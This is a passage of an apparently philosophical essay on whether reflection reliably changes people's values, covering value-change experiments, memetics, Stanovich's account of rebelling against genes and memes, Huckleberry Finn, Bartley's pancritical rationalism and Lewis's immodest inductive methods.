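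An experiment that Maio and colleagues published in 2009 is the most troubling of these for anyone who hopes that value change follows good reasons. They modernised Rokeach's procedure and divided 175 students into groups, each with different target values: concern for others, personal success and power, tradition and security, or novelty and independence. After ranking their own values, the students saw a ranking with the target values at the top, which the researchers had invented but attributed to the students' peers. The students then read a short essay on the importance of the target values and wrote about why their peers might value them. Overall, the target values rose and the opposite values fell.

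If a procedure can make one group care more about other people and another care more about power, the fact that it works is not evidence that either change was good. The result also fits poorly with Grube's view, unless students see themselves as ambitious as well as kind. But the researchers measured the change at the end of the session, which doesn't show that it lasted. Waddell's students had also changed by the end of their session.

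Even looking at a few pictures can change how people rate their values. In a 2019 experiment that Russo and colleagues describe, Ye and Ng showed ten pictures to Chinese students, many of whom identified with both Chinese and Western culture. Students who saw Western pictures gave more importance to success and independence, while those who saw Chinese pictures gave more importance to tradition and to other people. Each shift was about 0.4 of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect. Because the students were given no argument, this looks more like a change in which values they had in mind than a revision of their values.

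Several of these experiments draw on Bardi and Goodwin's theory of value change. According to the theory, a song or picture can bring a value to mind, and a person who rates her values at that moment will rate it higher. The change usually fades unless similar experiences recur or the person consciously reconsiders what matters to her. A test given straight after a session therefore cannot show whether she has gained a new value or has only been reminded of one she already held.

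Few of the experiments included a later test. The best evidence of a lasting change comes from Arieli, Grant and Sagiv (2014), who spent half an hour trying to make Israeli students more benevolent. The students read scientific evidence that people are kinder than most of us suppose, ticked off helpful things they had done, recalled a time they had helped someone, and wrote an essay to persuade others that benevolence matters. Control students did similar exercises about personality. In an experiment with 58 students, the effect remained after four weeks, at about 0.43 standard deviations. The exercises combined evidence, memory and argument, much as a thoughtful person might. But the students argued for only one side, and a similar half hour promoting ambition might have changed their values just as much.

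Two of the experiments resemble experiments in living. Döring and Hillbrink showed teenagers scenes from *Into the Wild*, a film about a young man who gives up his possessions and goes to live in the wilderness. Afterwards, the teenagers cared less about tradition and security and more about the welfare of all people and nature. They had followed another person's experiment, as readers of Mill's *Autobiography* do, but saw only the scenes the researchers had chosen. The other experiment confined four people for 180 days in a simulated space mission. It was long and immersive enough to change someone, but it had only four participants and no control group, so we can learn little from it about why they changed.

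The review probably makes values look easier to change than they are, because it included only peer-reviewed articles and so would have missed unpublished failures. Outside the laboratory, values seem fairly stable. Russo and colleagues report moderate to high stability from young adulthood onwards, citing a review by Schuster and colleagues of studies that followed people over time. The usual measure is rank-order stability, which is high when the people who care more about tradition than others do still care more than others years later. It can be high even if everybody comes to care more about tradition.

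The same review found that values tend to change when people go to university, become parents, migrate or live through a war. People often think hard at such times, so reflection may have contributed. But a war can change what someone cares about whether or not she reflects on it, just as news of a death took away the outgoing person's taste for company.

### Reasons and moral verdicts

Researchers have also tested whether reasons change people's minds about moral questions. Matthew Stanley and colleagues, in *Reasons Probably Won't Change Your Mind* (2018), gave people moral dilemmas with two options. After choosing, participants read reasons for their own choice, for the other option, or for both, and then chose again. Opposing reasons changed more minds than supporting ones, but the difference was small, and most people kept their first choice whatever they read. Participants also rated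 the reasons on their own side more favourably.

People who never change their minds when they meet an opposing reason are not necessarily irrational, because they may have already considered it. But rating the same reason as better when it supports their own view is harder to defend.

However, moral judgments can change within about a week. In *How Stable Are Moral Judgments?* (2022), Paul Rehren and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong asked people to judge the same acts three times, six to eight days apart. Many ratings changed, although the researchers gave them no new arguments in between. Perhaps people defend a choice they made a few minutes ago but judge differently once they have forgotten it. Whatever the cause, a changed judgment is poor evidence that the person found a good reason for it.

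In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that, despite their training, professional philosophers were influenced by the order in which they read moral cases about as much as other people were. The cases included versions of the trolley problem. In one version, a bystander can save five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it towards one person. In another, he can save them only by pushing someone into its path. People tend to judge the diversion more harshly if they have just read about the push. The order of the cases also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

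In a second study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider different versions of the case before answering. This did not reduce the effects of order. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on the issue or had a settled opinion about it. So order matters in practice as well as in formal models of reflective equilibrium. These results are limited evidence about ultimate values, because a philosopher who changes her mind about a trolley case probably cares about human life as much as she did before.

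The strongest evidence that moral arguments can change behaviour comes from teaching. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 students in large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each group read an article, could watch a video, and discussed the topic for fifty minutes. Afterwards, 43 per cent of the meat group agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group.

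The researchers also obtained campus food receipts for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share that included meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the meat group and stayed at 52 per cent in the other group. This change matters because students do not usually choose their lunch to please a philosophy teacher. But they may have bought less meat because they had learned about factory farms, because the video upset them, or because their classmates seemed to disapprove. If they learned that farm animals suffer more than they had thought, a concern about suffering that they already had would explain the change, and their ultimate values may not have changed.

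Joshua May and Victor Kumar take a more favourable view of moral reasoning. In *Moral Reasoning and Emotion* (2018), they argue that reasoning and emotion work together in moral judgement, and that people can revise their moral views by noticing that they treat similar cases differently. In this way, the woman who cared about dogs and horses but not pigs could come to care about pigs too. On this view, a change that involves strong feeling can still be a response to reasons.

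If May and Kumar are right, reading a printed list of reasons for a few minutes is a poor test of what reasoning can do. People usually hear moral arguments from friends and opponents over months or years, and may resist an argument at first but accept it later. Rokeach's students slightly support this, since their attitudes to civil rights changed only after the first three weeks. But the longer a change takes, the more other causes could have produced it, so the slow reasoning that May and Kumar have most hope for is also the hardest to test.

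### Four kinds of reliability

If reliable revision means only that reflection makes people change more than they otherwise would, the evidence is mixed but mostly positive. Maio and Olson's students changed their ratings when they looked for reasons, and the philosophy students ate less meat. But McLellan's students did not change when they had to interpret the data themselves, and Stanley's participants mostly kept their first choice.

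There is much less evidence that such changes follow relevant considerations. The meat study offers the best evidence, because its students read and discussed an argument that bears directly on what they then did. A stronger test would compare good arguments with bad ones that are equally vivid and come from equally respectable people. If the bad arguments worked just as well, something other than the reasons would have to explain the change. The results with fictitious peer rankings suggest that this could happen.

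Results seem least repeatable over short periods. The order of two cases can change a philosopher's verdict, and ten pictures can change a student's ratings. But over years, most people's values stay fairly stable relative to other people's, so these short-term changes may be small fluctuations around more settled values. The research lacks a study that takes people through a long period of reflection more than once, or gives similar people the same considerations in different orders, and then checks whether the results still differ a year later.

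No experiment can establish that reflection leads people to the correct values unless we already know which values those are. Agreement among good reasoners is an uncertain substitute for that knowledge. McLellan scored his students on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's test of moral reasoning and found that those at the higher levels had more similar values, and that those at the highest level also had the most stable ones. We would expect this if better reasoning led people towards the same values. But Kohlberg's highest level consists largely of reasoning from principles of justice and equality, so the test may have selected students who already shared those values. McLellan also compared different students at one time and did not follow any of them as their reasoning improved.

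## Rationality as a memeplex, and the standpoint from which memes are judged

Students who look for reasons why they value equality assume that a value should have reasons behind it, and a student bothered by a conflict between two of her values assumes that they should fit together. People learn such rules largely from one another, which is presumably why the critic on LessWrong suggested that one might view rationality as a memeplex. But people also learn religions, fashions and superstitions from one another, so it is not obvious what entitles us to judge those by the rules of good reasoning.

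### Memes and memeplexes

The biologist Richard Dawkins introduced the word "meme" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). He called genes replicators because they make copies of themselves and their features affect how many copies are made. He suggested that tunes, catchphrases, fashions and ways of making pots are replicators too, since people imitate one another. As the psychologist Susan Blackmore explains in *Gene and Meme*, Dawkins thought that evolution would follow wherever replicators were copied with slight errors, whatever they were made of.

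The fundamental insight of memetics, according to Stanovich in *Rationality, Evolution, and the Meme Concept*, is that a belief may spread without being true or helping the person who holds it. People forward a chain letter, for example, because it threatens bad luck to anyone who breaks the chain, although forwarding it gains them nothing. Writers often call memes selfish or speak of their interests, but this is shorthand. A meme has no aims, and its "interest" is only whatever would lead people to copy it.

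Blackmore popularised the word "memeplex" in *The Meme Machine* (1999). Dawkins had already described how memes might support one another, using the example of God and hell. Fear of hell makes a believer slower to give up her belief in God, and that belief gives her a reason to keep fearing hell.

### Which parts of reasoning people learn

In his Big Questions Online essay *How Can Science Help Us Make Better Choices?*, Stanovich describes logic, probability and scientific reasoning as "mindware", a word he takes from the cognitive scientist David Perkins. Many people never acquire much of it. For example, suppose a virus infects one person in a thousand, and a test always detects it but also gives a positive result for 5 per cent of healthy people. If a person picked at random tests positive, how likely is she to have the virus? People most commonly answer 95 per cent, but the chance is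 about 2 per cent, because in a group of a thousand the test is positive for the one person who is infected and about fifty who are not.

In a review of *The Robot's Rebellion*, Sven Walter uses another famous problem to argue that hard thinking alone seldom gets anyone to the right answer. People read a description of a woman called Linda and judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Walter says that someone who keeps making this mistake needs a class in probability theory, and that exercising their analytical skills won't help.

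These norms seem to support one another, as the parts of a memeplex should. Someone who demands evidence has more use for probability, because it lets her work out how much weight to give a piece of evidence. She can use logic to find which of her beliefs conflict, and so where she needs evidence. The norms also keep out competing memes. Stanovich recommends the principle of falsifiability, that a claim should be open to refutation, as an inoculation against many kinds of useless belief. A person who has learned it will be harder to convert to astrology, for example.

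It is less clear that people acquire the norms as a package. In the Beautiful Minds interview *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*, Stanovich describes a test of twenty components of rational thinking. Probabilistic and scientific reasoning correlate with cognitive ability at about 0.45 to 0.55, and resistance to framing and overconfidence at about 0.25 to 0.35. The tendency to judge evidence by whether it suits one's own side does not correlate with intelligence. Stanovich sees no reason to expect the components to cluster as the parts of intelligence do, because they depend on different knowledge and fail in different ways. Rationality may therefore be a memeplex in textbooks and universities, which teach the norms together, but a looser collection in most people's heads. Test scores can't settle this, because they don't show whether each norm spreads better alongside the others.

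Some parts of reasoning are not memes. Evans and Stanovich (2013) distinguish fast, autonomous processes, which supply a default response, from processes that support hypothetical thinking and depend on working memory. Hypothetical thinking requires imagining a situation without confusing it with the real one. A small child who holds a banana to her ear and talks into it can already do this, and nobody had to teach her. But whether reasoning is learned does not determine whether it is fast or slow. A statistician who immediately spots the error in the virus problem is using a cultural norm that practice has made automatic.

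So the memeplex, if there is one, consists of norms and techniques that people add to capacities they already have. It could not include all of rationality, because a pupil who could not follow any argument could not learn logic by being given arguments.

### Whether people copy ideas

The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber thinks memes are the wrong way to explain culture. In *An Epidemiology of Representations*, he argues that people rarely try to copy what they see and hear. Someone who watches a friend make a soufflé wants to make a good soufflé, not to repeat the friend's gestures, mistakes included. Similarly, a listener takes a speaker's words as evidence of what she means and uses them, together with what he already knows, to construct a thought of his own. The On Memetics blog post *Is cultural evolution different because it is constructive?* (2014) quotes an example from Sperber and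 Nicolas Claidière, in which a student taking lecture notes corrects the lecturer's spelling mistake without a second thought, since she isn't trying to make an exact copy.

Sperber argues that recipes, songs and ideologies can stay recognisable for generations, even if people alter almost everything they pass on, because the alterations tend in the same directions, towards what he calls cultural attractors. For example, a hundred students' notes spell a word the same way because the students all know the word already. In *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000), he adds that one item can closely resemble another, and be linked to it by a chain of causes, without having inherited its features in the way that memetics requires. He later allowed a place for selection in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014), which holds that cultural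 evolution consists of attraction and works by selection only under certain circumstances.

Sperber's account fits much of rationality better than the chain letter does. A student copying a proof that contains a slip may correct it, because she can work out what the line should have been. But attraction doesn't guarantee truth, so such repairs don't show that logic is in better standing than a mere meme. People can also repair a garbled ghost story, and Sperber uses attraction to explain ideas of dragons and spirits, which he thinks catch on because they so directly contradict what people take for granted about animals and bodies.

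Defenders of memetics find their best evidence in history. *'Viral' Hunts?* (Hofhuis and Boudry, 2019) applies memetics to the European witch persecutions, in which courts executed tens of thousands of people. Specialists now mostly reject the many proposals that some group, such as the clergy, the rich, or men, secretly benefited from the persecutions. The trials were expensive and erratic, persecutors rarely got their victims' property, around a quarter of the victims were men, and the persecutors seem to have been sincerely afraid.

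Yet the idea of witchcraft looked as though it had been designed to keep the trials going. Since witches supposedly met at nocturnal sabbats, interrogators had a reason to ask each suspect whom she had seen there, and torture produced names. Since witches could supposedly fly, the names could come from distant towns. In the persecutions around Trier, which peaked in about 1590, one suspect named sixty accomplices. The dead included Dietrich Flade, the president of the university, who had supervised witch trials. Hofhuis and Boudry suggest that the elements of the belief came together by accident, and that the versions that caused more trials were the ones that lasted.

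This explanation works even if copying is imperfect, as long as the copies are similar enough that some versions keep causing more trials than others. It is harder to rule out the simpler explanation that frightened people who torture suspects will get names whatever else they believe. Comparing places that used torture but differed in whether people believed in the sabbat would help decide between the two.

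In an earlier article, *Parasites of the mind* (2018), Boudry and Hofhuis think that only certain systems of false belief work against the people who hold them, and they reject the view that all culture consists of selfish memes. So on their view, calling rationality a memeplex would leave open whether it is a parasite. The witch trials are still a reason to be cautious about rationality. Hofhuis and Boudry quote the philosopher Geoffrey Scarre, who calls the prosecutions "a rational activity" given what people believed at the time. Interrogators demanded evidence, but their method of seeking confessions and following up the names they were given could confirm almost anything.

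### Stanovich's rebellion

Stanovich's *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004) starts from Dawkins's description of living bodies as vehicles that genes have built. People exist because bodies like theirs were good at passing on genes, but it doesn't follow that passing on genes is good for people. Passing on her genes does not preserve a woman, since a descendant five generations later shares only about one thirty-second of them. Dawkins thought it quite probable that Elizabeth II had no genes from her ancestor William the Conqueror.

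Natural selection could not equip human beings with a fixed response to every situation. Blackmore, in a review of *The Robot's Rebellion*, explains this with Stanovich's comparison to a robot on Mars. Signals from Earth take too long to reach the robot to steer it, so the engineers give it general goals and a flexible intelligence. The robot may then use its intelligence in ways that no longer serve the engineers. The liking for sugar and fat that helped our ancestors survive now makes many people ill, but they can recognise this and eat something else. Stanovich attributes the craving to a set of autonomous systems in the brain, and the ability to override it to what he calls the analytic system.

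Walter finds parts of this unconvincing. He can see how a taste for fat once helped people's genes, but not how getting the Linda problem wrong ever could have. Stanovich's account could still hold if the errors came from shortcuts that usually work, even if some of the errors themselves were never useful. In the Beautiful Minds interview, Stanovich says that the great majority of autonomous responses are rational.

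A person who resists her genes may still not be serving herself, because her goals may come from memes. A martyr dies for an idea, overriding the strongest desires that natural selection gave her. Stanovich sorts memes by whether they spread and whether they benefit the people who carry them. Chain letters spread without benefiting anyone. Much of the mindware of rationality seems to benefit those who have it but to spread only with the help of schools.

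To tell which memes are worth keeping, Stanovich distinguishes memes that people acquire reflectively from those they acquire unreflectively. Blackmore's examples of unreflectively acquired memes are childhood religion and teenage fashions. People acquire memes reflectively when they evaluate a theory, try out a game and enjoy it, or think about a moral principle before adopting it. In the interview, Stanovich advises people to be especially suspicious of memes they got from parents, relatives and peers early in life, because children have not yet developed the capacity to test them.

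Stanovich also has tests for the memes themselves. According to Philosophy for Life's *Keith Stanovich and The Robot's Rebellion*, a blogger's summary of another interview, he thinks people should accept only memes that reflect reality accurately and do not prevent them from taking up other memes later, and should avoid memes that resist evaluation.

These tests work well on the recruit to a sect. Its doctrine is probably false, he loses his savings and his relationship with his sister because of it, and the sect teaches him to treat doubt as a defect in himself. The tests work less well on ultimate values. If desires cannot be true or false, as Hume thought, the first test does not apply to them. The second counts against every lifelong commitment, since a person who takes vows or has a child gives up other lives that she might have come to want. The third favors commitments that stay open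 to doubt, but Nora's son would not think better of her devotion to him if she kept questioning it.

By Stanovich's own distinction, even a preference for evidence is usually an unreflectively acquired meme, because children hear "how do you know?" from parents and teachers long before they can evaluate the question. A person can examine this preference later, but she will be using other norms that she acquired in the same way.

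### Wanting to want

Stanovich takes his account of how people criticise their own goals from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In a 1971 essay, Frankfurt argued that persons differ from other creatures in having second-order desires. An addict may want the drug and also want not to want it. If the craving moves him to take the drug, he acts against his desire about which of his desires should win, and Frankfurt thought this is why he can feel like a helpless bystander to his own action. Frankfurt used the word "wanton" for a creature that has desires but does not care which of them moves it.

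A LessWrong post, *Stanovich on CEV*, reproduces several pages in which Stanovich extends the idea to a third level. In his example, a smoker called John has a first-order preference to smoke and a second-order preference not to have that preference. He can then ask which of the two matters more to him, and his answer is a third-order judgment.

If John cares more about his wish to be rid of the preference, his third-order judgment ratifies the second-order one. He will be under more pressure to change, and may join a programme for people who want to stop, see his doctor and keep out of smoky bars. If he cares more about smoking, he is unlikely to do any of these things, and in time he may stop wishing that he did not want to smoke. In both cases the three levels can come to agree, a state that Stanovich, following the philosopher Robert Nozick, calls rational integration. John can reach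 it as a contented smoker or non-smoker, much as Ruth could settle on the farm or abroad, so the aim of integration does not determine which he should become.

People who can rank their desires may still not do so. Stanovich argues in *Higher-order preferences and the master rationality motive* (2008) that critiquing one's goals also requires a motive. He borrows one from Velleman, the desire to act in accordance with reasons, and suggests that psychologists could measure how strongly people have it. If he is right, even a person's most thorough examination of her desires starts from a desire, as a Humean would expect.

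Stanovich sees no good reason to treat a person's highest-level judgment, such as John's, as the true self, though he says philosophers have tended to do so. Gary Watson had objected to Frankfurt in 1975 that a second-order desire is only another desire, and that being about a desire gives it no special authority. People's higher-order preferences also depend on accidents. In the Big Questions Online essay, Stanovich describes someone who sees a documentary about children in Pakistan who sew footballs instead of going to school. Two weeks later he finds himself avoiding the more expensive union-made ball. He would prefer not to prefer the cheaper one, but markets make cheap and popular tastes so easy to satisfy that he may decide it can't be so bad if everyone does it. If so, convenience has changed his second-order preference, although he has learned nothing new about the children.

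For Stanovich, no top level has final authority, and a person can examine any value only while relying on other values. He illustrates this with an image from the philosopher Otto Neurath. Sailors who find rotten planks in their boat would do best to repair it ashore, but if they can't reach land, they have to stand on some planks while they replace others. Similarly, John can use his concern for his health to criticise his smoking, and on another day he can ask whether that concern has become an obsession.

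Stanovich admits that this may fail, because the values a person uses to judge the others may be the faulty ones. The sect's recruit misses his sister but wants to stop, because he has learned that such attachments hold people back. When he asks himself which desire matters more, he answers as the leader has taught him to. All his higher judgments agree that he should stop missing her, even though his longing for her is the only sound value he has left.

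### Huckleberry Finn

The best-known case of this kind is in Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck is helping Jim, an enslaved man, escape down the Mississippi. Everyone who brought Huck up approved of slavery, and he believes he is stealing from Jim's owner, who never harmed him. His conscience troubles him so much that he sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. When two armed men looking for runaways ask whether the man on his raft is white or black, Huck finds he cannot tell them the truth and says the man is white. Afterwards he thinks he has done wrong, and blames weakness and a bad start in life.

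Stanovich agrees that in this case a reader should side with Huck's gut reaction against his principle. He can explain why without giving up the rebellion, because Huck acquired the memes that make him feel guilty without reflecting on them. With better analytical skills and better critical memes, Huck could have rejected the principle himself.

Perhaps he could, but many educated people of the time thought about slavery at length and still defended it. Rational integration would not have been enough either, because Huck could have achieved it by hardening himself until he no longer minded handing Jim over. He needed to treat his reluctance as a sign that something was wrong with the principle, and neither consistency nor a habit of reflection guarantees that a person will do that.

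In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), the philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck's refusal to betray Jim was more than a lucky impulse. During their time on the raft, Huck has listened to Jim's hopes and worries and has come to see him as a person much like himself. Arpaly argues that this stops Huck from betraying him, though Huck never puts it into words or concludes that Jim should be free. He is responding to what makes it right to help Jim. A boy who kept quiet because he feared the men with guns would have done the same act without deserving credit. On Arpaly's view, people can respond to good reasons without recognising them as reasons, and can be more rational when they act against their considered judgment than when they act on it.

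Hilary Kornblith raises a more general doubt in *On Reflection* (2012). People reflect because their ordinary beliefs and desires may mislead them, but their reflective judgments come from the same minds and may mislead them too. If every judgment needed a higher one to approve it, the checking would never end. Kornblith also draws on evidence that people are poor at detecting what has influenced them. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the rightmost pair, but none mentioned its position when giving their reasons. Reflecting in this way makes people surer of their choices without improving them.

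Arpaly and Kornblith give good grounds for denying reflection the last word, but not for preferring gut reactions. Stanovich mentions people who recoil at a disfigured face after a lifetime of commitment to inclusion. Their principle is the better guide, and the feeling is what they should revise. Huck's case looks similar from the inside, since he too feels a strong pull against something he sincerely believes. Readers tell the two cases apart by using their own moral views.

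Other people can sometimes correct mistakes that a person's own higher-order judgments cannot. In the interview, Stanovich says that science works because researchers with different biases check one another, and stops working when they all share the same bias. A friend who thought slavery was wrong could have helped Huck, but the people he might have asked in his town would have told him to turn Jim in.

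### Why side with the person

Blackmore accepts Stanovich's account of genes, memes and vehicles, and agrees that there is no neutral standpoint from which to evaluate memes and no inner self in the brain that watches and decides. So she asks, "But why then should I (whatever that is) side with the vehicle?" Someone who thinks people are ruining the planet might put the ecosystem first. Others might care most about the long survival of the human species, or even think that great science and literature matter more than any creature. Blackmore ended her own book by claiming that there is no one to rebel.

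The objection is sound if siding with the person means promoting her survival and happiness. People are no more obliged to serve their bodies because they are vehicles than to serve their genes because they are survival machines. But siding with the person can also mean acting on the values she holds after examining them as well as she can. People can value any of Blackmore's alternatives. A woman who still puts the ecosystem ahead of humanity after thinking hard about it, and acts accordingly, has sided with herself in this sense.

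Blackmore could ask why anyone should act on their own examined values either. Stanovich can answer that the same question arises about serving genes, ecosystems or literature, so the lack of a neutral standpoint gives none of them an advantage. A person deciding what to care about has to begin with what she already cares about. Followers of Parfit would object that the badness of agony gives everyone a reason to avoid it, whatever they care about. If they are right, there is a neutral standpoint, and Blackmore and Stanovich are both wrong to deny it.

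This answer does not need an inner self. A town council can amend its own rules by following the procedures in those rules, and it needs no extra member to do so. Similarly, John's brain can contain a desire to smoke, a wish to be rid of that desire, and the plan that gets him to a clinic, without a separate inner self that has all three.

This answer weakens Stanovich's picture of the person as a third party with interests of her own, besides the genes and the memes. If her interests are whatever she values after reflection, and she reflects with values and norms that she got from genes and memes, she is much less independent of them than the word "rebellion" suggests. Even a martyr who has examined her faith and kept it may be acting in her own interests. Stanovich can question whether she examined it properly, but he has to judge that by his own norms.

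### What an origin in copying proves

Children learn the multiplication table by repeating it after a teacher, and nobody thinks this makes it doubtful that seven eights are fifty-six. Anyone can check this by counting seven rows of eight coins. Similarly, someone who doubts the answer to the virus problem can test many people and see how many of the positive results are false. Good and bad norms can both spread by copying, so the fact that people copied a norm does not show whether it is good.

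A norm's popularity is therefore poor evidence in its favour. If people would have adopted the demand for evidence whether or not it was any good, its acceptance by most educated people proves very little. Someone who demands evidence only because her teachers did is no better placed than someone who fasts only because his parents did. In *Break the shackles of genes and memes and escape to utopia* (Times Higher Education, 2004), a review of Stanovich's book, Harold Thimbleby remarks that the science we would use to filter our memes is itself a meme. Science can still be a good filter, but we need a reason to think so beyond the fact that it was passed on to us.

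Psychologists have looked for such grounds in how people respond to a norm once they understand it. Stanovich and West (1999), in *Discrepancies Between Normative and Descriptive Models of Decision Making*, examined several standard reasoning problems using Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky's principle that the better people understand a norm, the more they tend to follow it. If this holds for a norm, the people who follow it are probably doing more than imitating their teachers. This evidence is not conclusive, because the people who understand a norm best have often spent the most time among those who admire it.

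The usual reason for following the norms of rationality is that they help people get what they want. Stanovich calls this conception of rationality, which takes a person's desires as given, narrow rationality. It is nearly neutral between ultimate values, since accurate beliefs about how to achieve their ends help a monk, an arms dealer and a doctor alike. But it is neutral only because it cannot criticise those ends. Stanovich observes that on such a theory Hitler might count as rational, as long as he pursued his aims consistently.

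To criticise ends, a person needs what Stanovich calls broad rationality, and its standards are not neutral. They require that her desires fit together, stand up to questioning, and leave room for others. People who prize obedience or purity may hold the opposite standard, that a value is sound only if it stops a person from questioning her desires in this way. Reflection may also lead people to favour values that are easy to defend in words, as may have happened with Maio and Olson's students.

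Stanovich doubts that better reasoning would bring people's values together. He says that some political disputes, such as how much economic growth to give up for the environment, come from differences in what people value, and that it is "the height of myside bias" to expect more rational people to share one's own priorities. A person can still defend her standards to anyone who accepts enough of them, and she can improve them one at a time. But suppose Ruth's father believes that one shouldn't weigh a family farm against other things. If she tells him that she has compared it fairly with a life abroad, she will not have answered him, because he thinks she was wrong to compare them at all.

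## Whether rational reflection could reject rationality

If Ruth proves to her father that she compared the farm fairly with a life abroad, she will have used the method he objects to. People who use reasoning to defend reasoning are in a similar position. The critic on LessWrong thought that rational reflection was unlikely to lead people to reject rationality. Even if that is right, it could mean that rationality is sound enough to survive careful examination, or only that people examine it by its own standards.

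Hume raised a version of this problem about learning from experience. Someone who argues that experience will be a good guide because it always has been is already relying on experience as a guide. Lipton's *Tracking Track Records* explains that Humeans think this argument is worse than an ordinary prediction because it is circular as well as unjustified. In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), Robert Nozick suggested why philosophers keep failing to find a better one. Natural selection shaped human reasoning in a world where certain facts held, such as that the future resembles the past, and our ancestors needed to use these facts, not prove them. This may explain why people trust reasoning, but it cannot show that they should, since biologists used reasoning to discover natural selection. Nozick thought people could still use some principles of reasoning to criticise and improve others.

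### Popper's faith and Bartley's alternative

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper considered a person who accepts only what argument or experience can support. She cannot support this policy by argument or experience without assuming it, so by her own standard she should drop it. Popper concluded that rationalists must start with a decision, which he called "an irrational faith in reason". He recommended that decision on moral grounds, because he thought people who put passion above argument end up settling disputes by violence.

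The American philosopher William Bartley thought that admitting rationalism needs a leap of faith conceded too much. *Pancritical Rationalism Re Examined* (Cíntora, 2024) explains that this admission gives any believer an easy reply to criticism. If even rationalists need a leap of faith, they have no right to complain when a Christian or a fascist makes a different one. In *The Retreat to Commitment* (1962), Bartley tried to remove the leap by separating rationality from justification. His rationalist holds all her beliefs open to criticism, including the belief that she should do so, and keeps those that have survived so far without claiming to have justified them.

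John Post argued that this position leads to a paradox, which The Popperian Podcast (2025) quotes in Bartley's own wording. It concerns two claims:

- (A) Every position is open to criticism.
- (B) Claim A is open to criticism.

Since A implies B, anyone who refutes B also refutes A. But refuting A is a way of criticising it, so it proves that A was open to criticism, as B states. Anyone who refuted B would therefore also prove it. So nobody can refute B, which makes B a position that is not open to criticism, and A is therefore false.

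Bartley replied, in a passage quoted in the mailing-list post *The retreat to commitment*, that B has too little content to be useful as a dogma. This seems right, since nobody could use B to defend a creed. Taliga, whose 2022 paper Cíntora examines, found a better answer. The paradox arises only if "open to criticism" means that someone could show the position to be false, rather than that someone could argue against it, perhaps unsuccessfully.

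Cíntora accepts this but thinks that Taliga's version counts too many beliefs as rational. On that version, people criticise a position by working out its consequences and comparing them with their own values. Suppose a man believes that Genesis is literally true, and he values agreement with Genesis more than simplicity. Whenever someone shows him a fossil, he invents a special explanation for it. He has listened to every criticism, and his belief has survived by his own values, so on this version he seems as rational as a geologist.

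Cíntora also points out that nobody can criticise the value of argument without arguing. Bartley himself called it an "absolute presupposition" of criticism, and Cíntora thinks this makes it look like a dogma. But it differs from the creationist's dogma in that both sides rely on it. A creationist who tells a rationalist that she has her faith and he has his is giving her an argument. He relies on everything she takes for granted, and he also relies on Genesis. This doesn't prove that argument is reliable, but it means he can't treat the two commitments as equals.

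### Methods that recommend themselves

Lewis's *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971) defines exactly when a way of reasoning passes its own test. An inductive method is a systematic way of letting evidence determine how strongly one believes things. People want an accurate method, but they need some method to estimate accuracy, and different methods give different estimates. Lewis compares this to the position of a shopper who finds that several consumer magazines have each ranked consumer magazines. She can't tell which ranking to trust unless she already knows which magazine is reliable.

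In Lewis's terms, a method recommends whichever method it estimates to be most accurate. A method is immodest if it recommends itself.

Suppose someone draws one ball from a large urn of black and white balls, and it is black. How likely is the next ball to be black? Rudolf Carnap studied a family of methods for estimating such probabilities by adding some imaginary balls, half of each colour, to the balls drawn so far. One method, which we can call cautious, adds two imaginary balls, so two of the three balls are black and the answer is 2/3. Another, which we can call bold, adds none, so the only ball is black and the answer is 1, or certainty.

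To measure the error of a forecast, count a black ball as 1 and a white ball as 0, and take the distance between the forecast and the result. According to the cautious method, the next ball has a 2/3 chance of being black, in which case its own forecast is off by 1/3, and a 1/3 chance of being white, in which case it is off by 2/3. Its estimate of its own error is therefore

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3}+\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3}=\tfrac{4}{9}\approx 0.44$$

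The bold forecast is exactly right if the ball is black and off by 1 if it is white. Under the cautious method's probabilities, the bold method's expected error is therefore 1/3, which is lower than the cautious method's own. Squaring the errors changes this result because it penalises large mistakes more heavily.

| Method making the estimate | Measure of error | Error of cautious method | Error of bold method | Method it recommends |
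|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Distance | 0.44 | 0.33 | Bold |
| Cautious | Squared distance | 0.22 | 0.33 | Cautious |
| Bold | Distance | 0.33 | 0 | Bold |
| Bold | Squared distance | 0.11 | 0 | Bold |

The bold method recommends itself on both measures, although being certain about an urn after one draw is absurd. Lewis also mentions a fortune-teller who asked her crystal ball whether crystal-gazing was reliable and saw the answer "Yes". So a method can be immodest without deserving any trust. But Lewis argues that a person can't keep trusting a method that isn't immodest. For example, someone who relies on the cautious method and measures error by distance should follow its recommendation and switch to the bold one.

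Carnap's own measure averaged squared errors over many possible samples, not just the one drawn. Lewis proved that on this measure exactly one of Carnap's methods is immodest, and that it is the bold one whenever the sample is empty or all of one colour. He preferred to give up the measure rather than conclude that people should be certain after one draw. His later paper, *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty*, discusses a change to the measure that makes all of Carnap's methods immodest, so that requiring immodesty cannot help anyone choose between them.

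If rational reflection endorses rationality, rationality avoids a serious objection, but crystal-gazing avoids it too if a fortune-teller looks into her crystal ball and sees that crystal-gazing works. She would probably see this whether or not it was true. Reflection's endorsement is worth more if reflection could easily have gone the other way. Careful reasoners' approval of rationality carries some weight because they often find fault with their own reasoning. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, for example, found that the order of two cases sways professional philosophers. But most of these findings concern how badly people apply the rules of reasoning, and researchers still relied on one of those rules, the demand for evidence, to make them.

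### Dropping a rule on other people's advice

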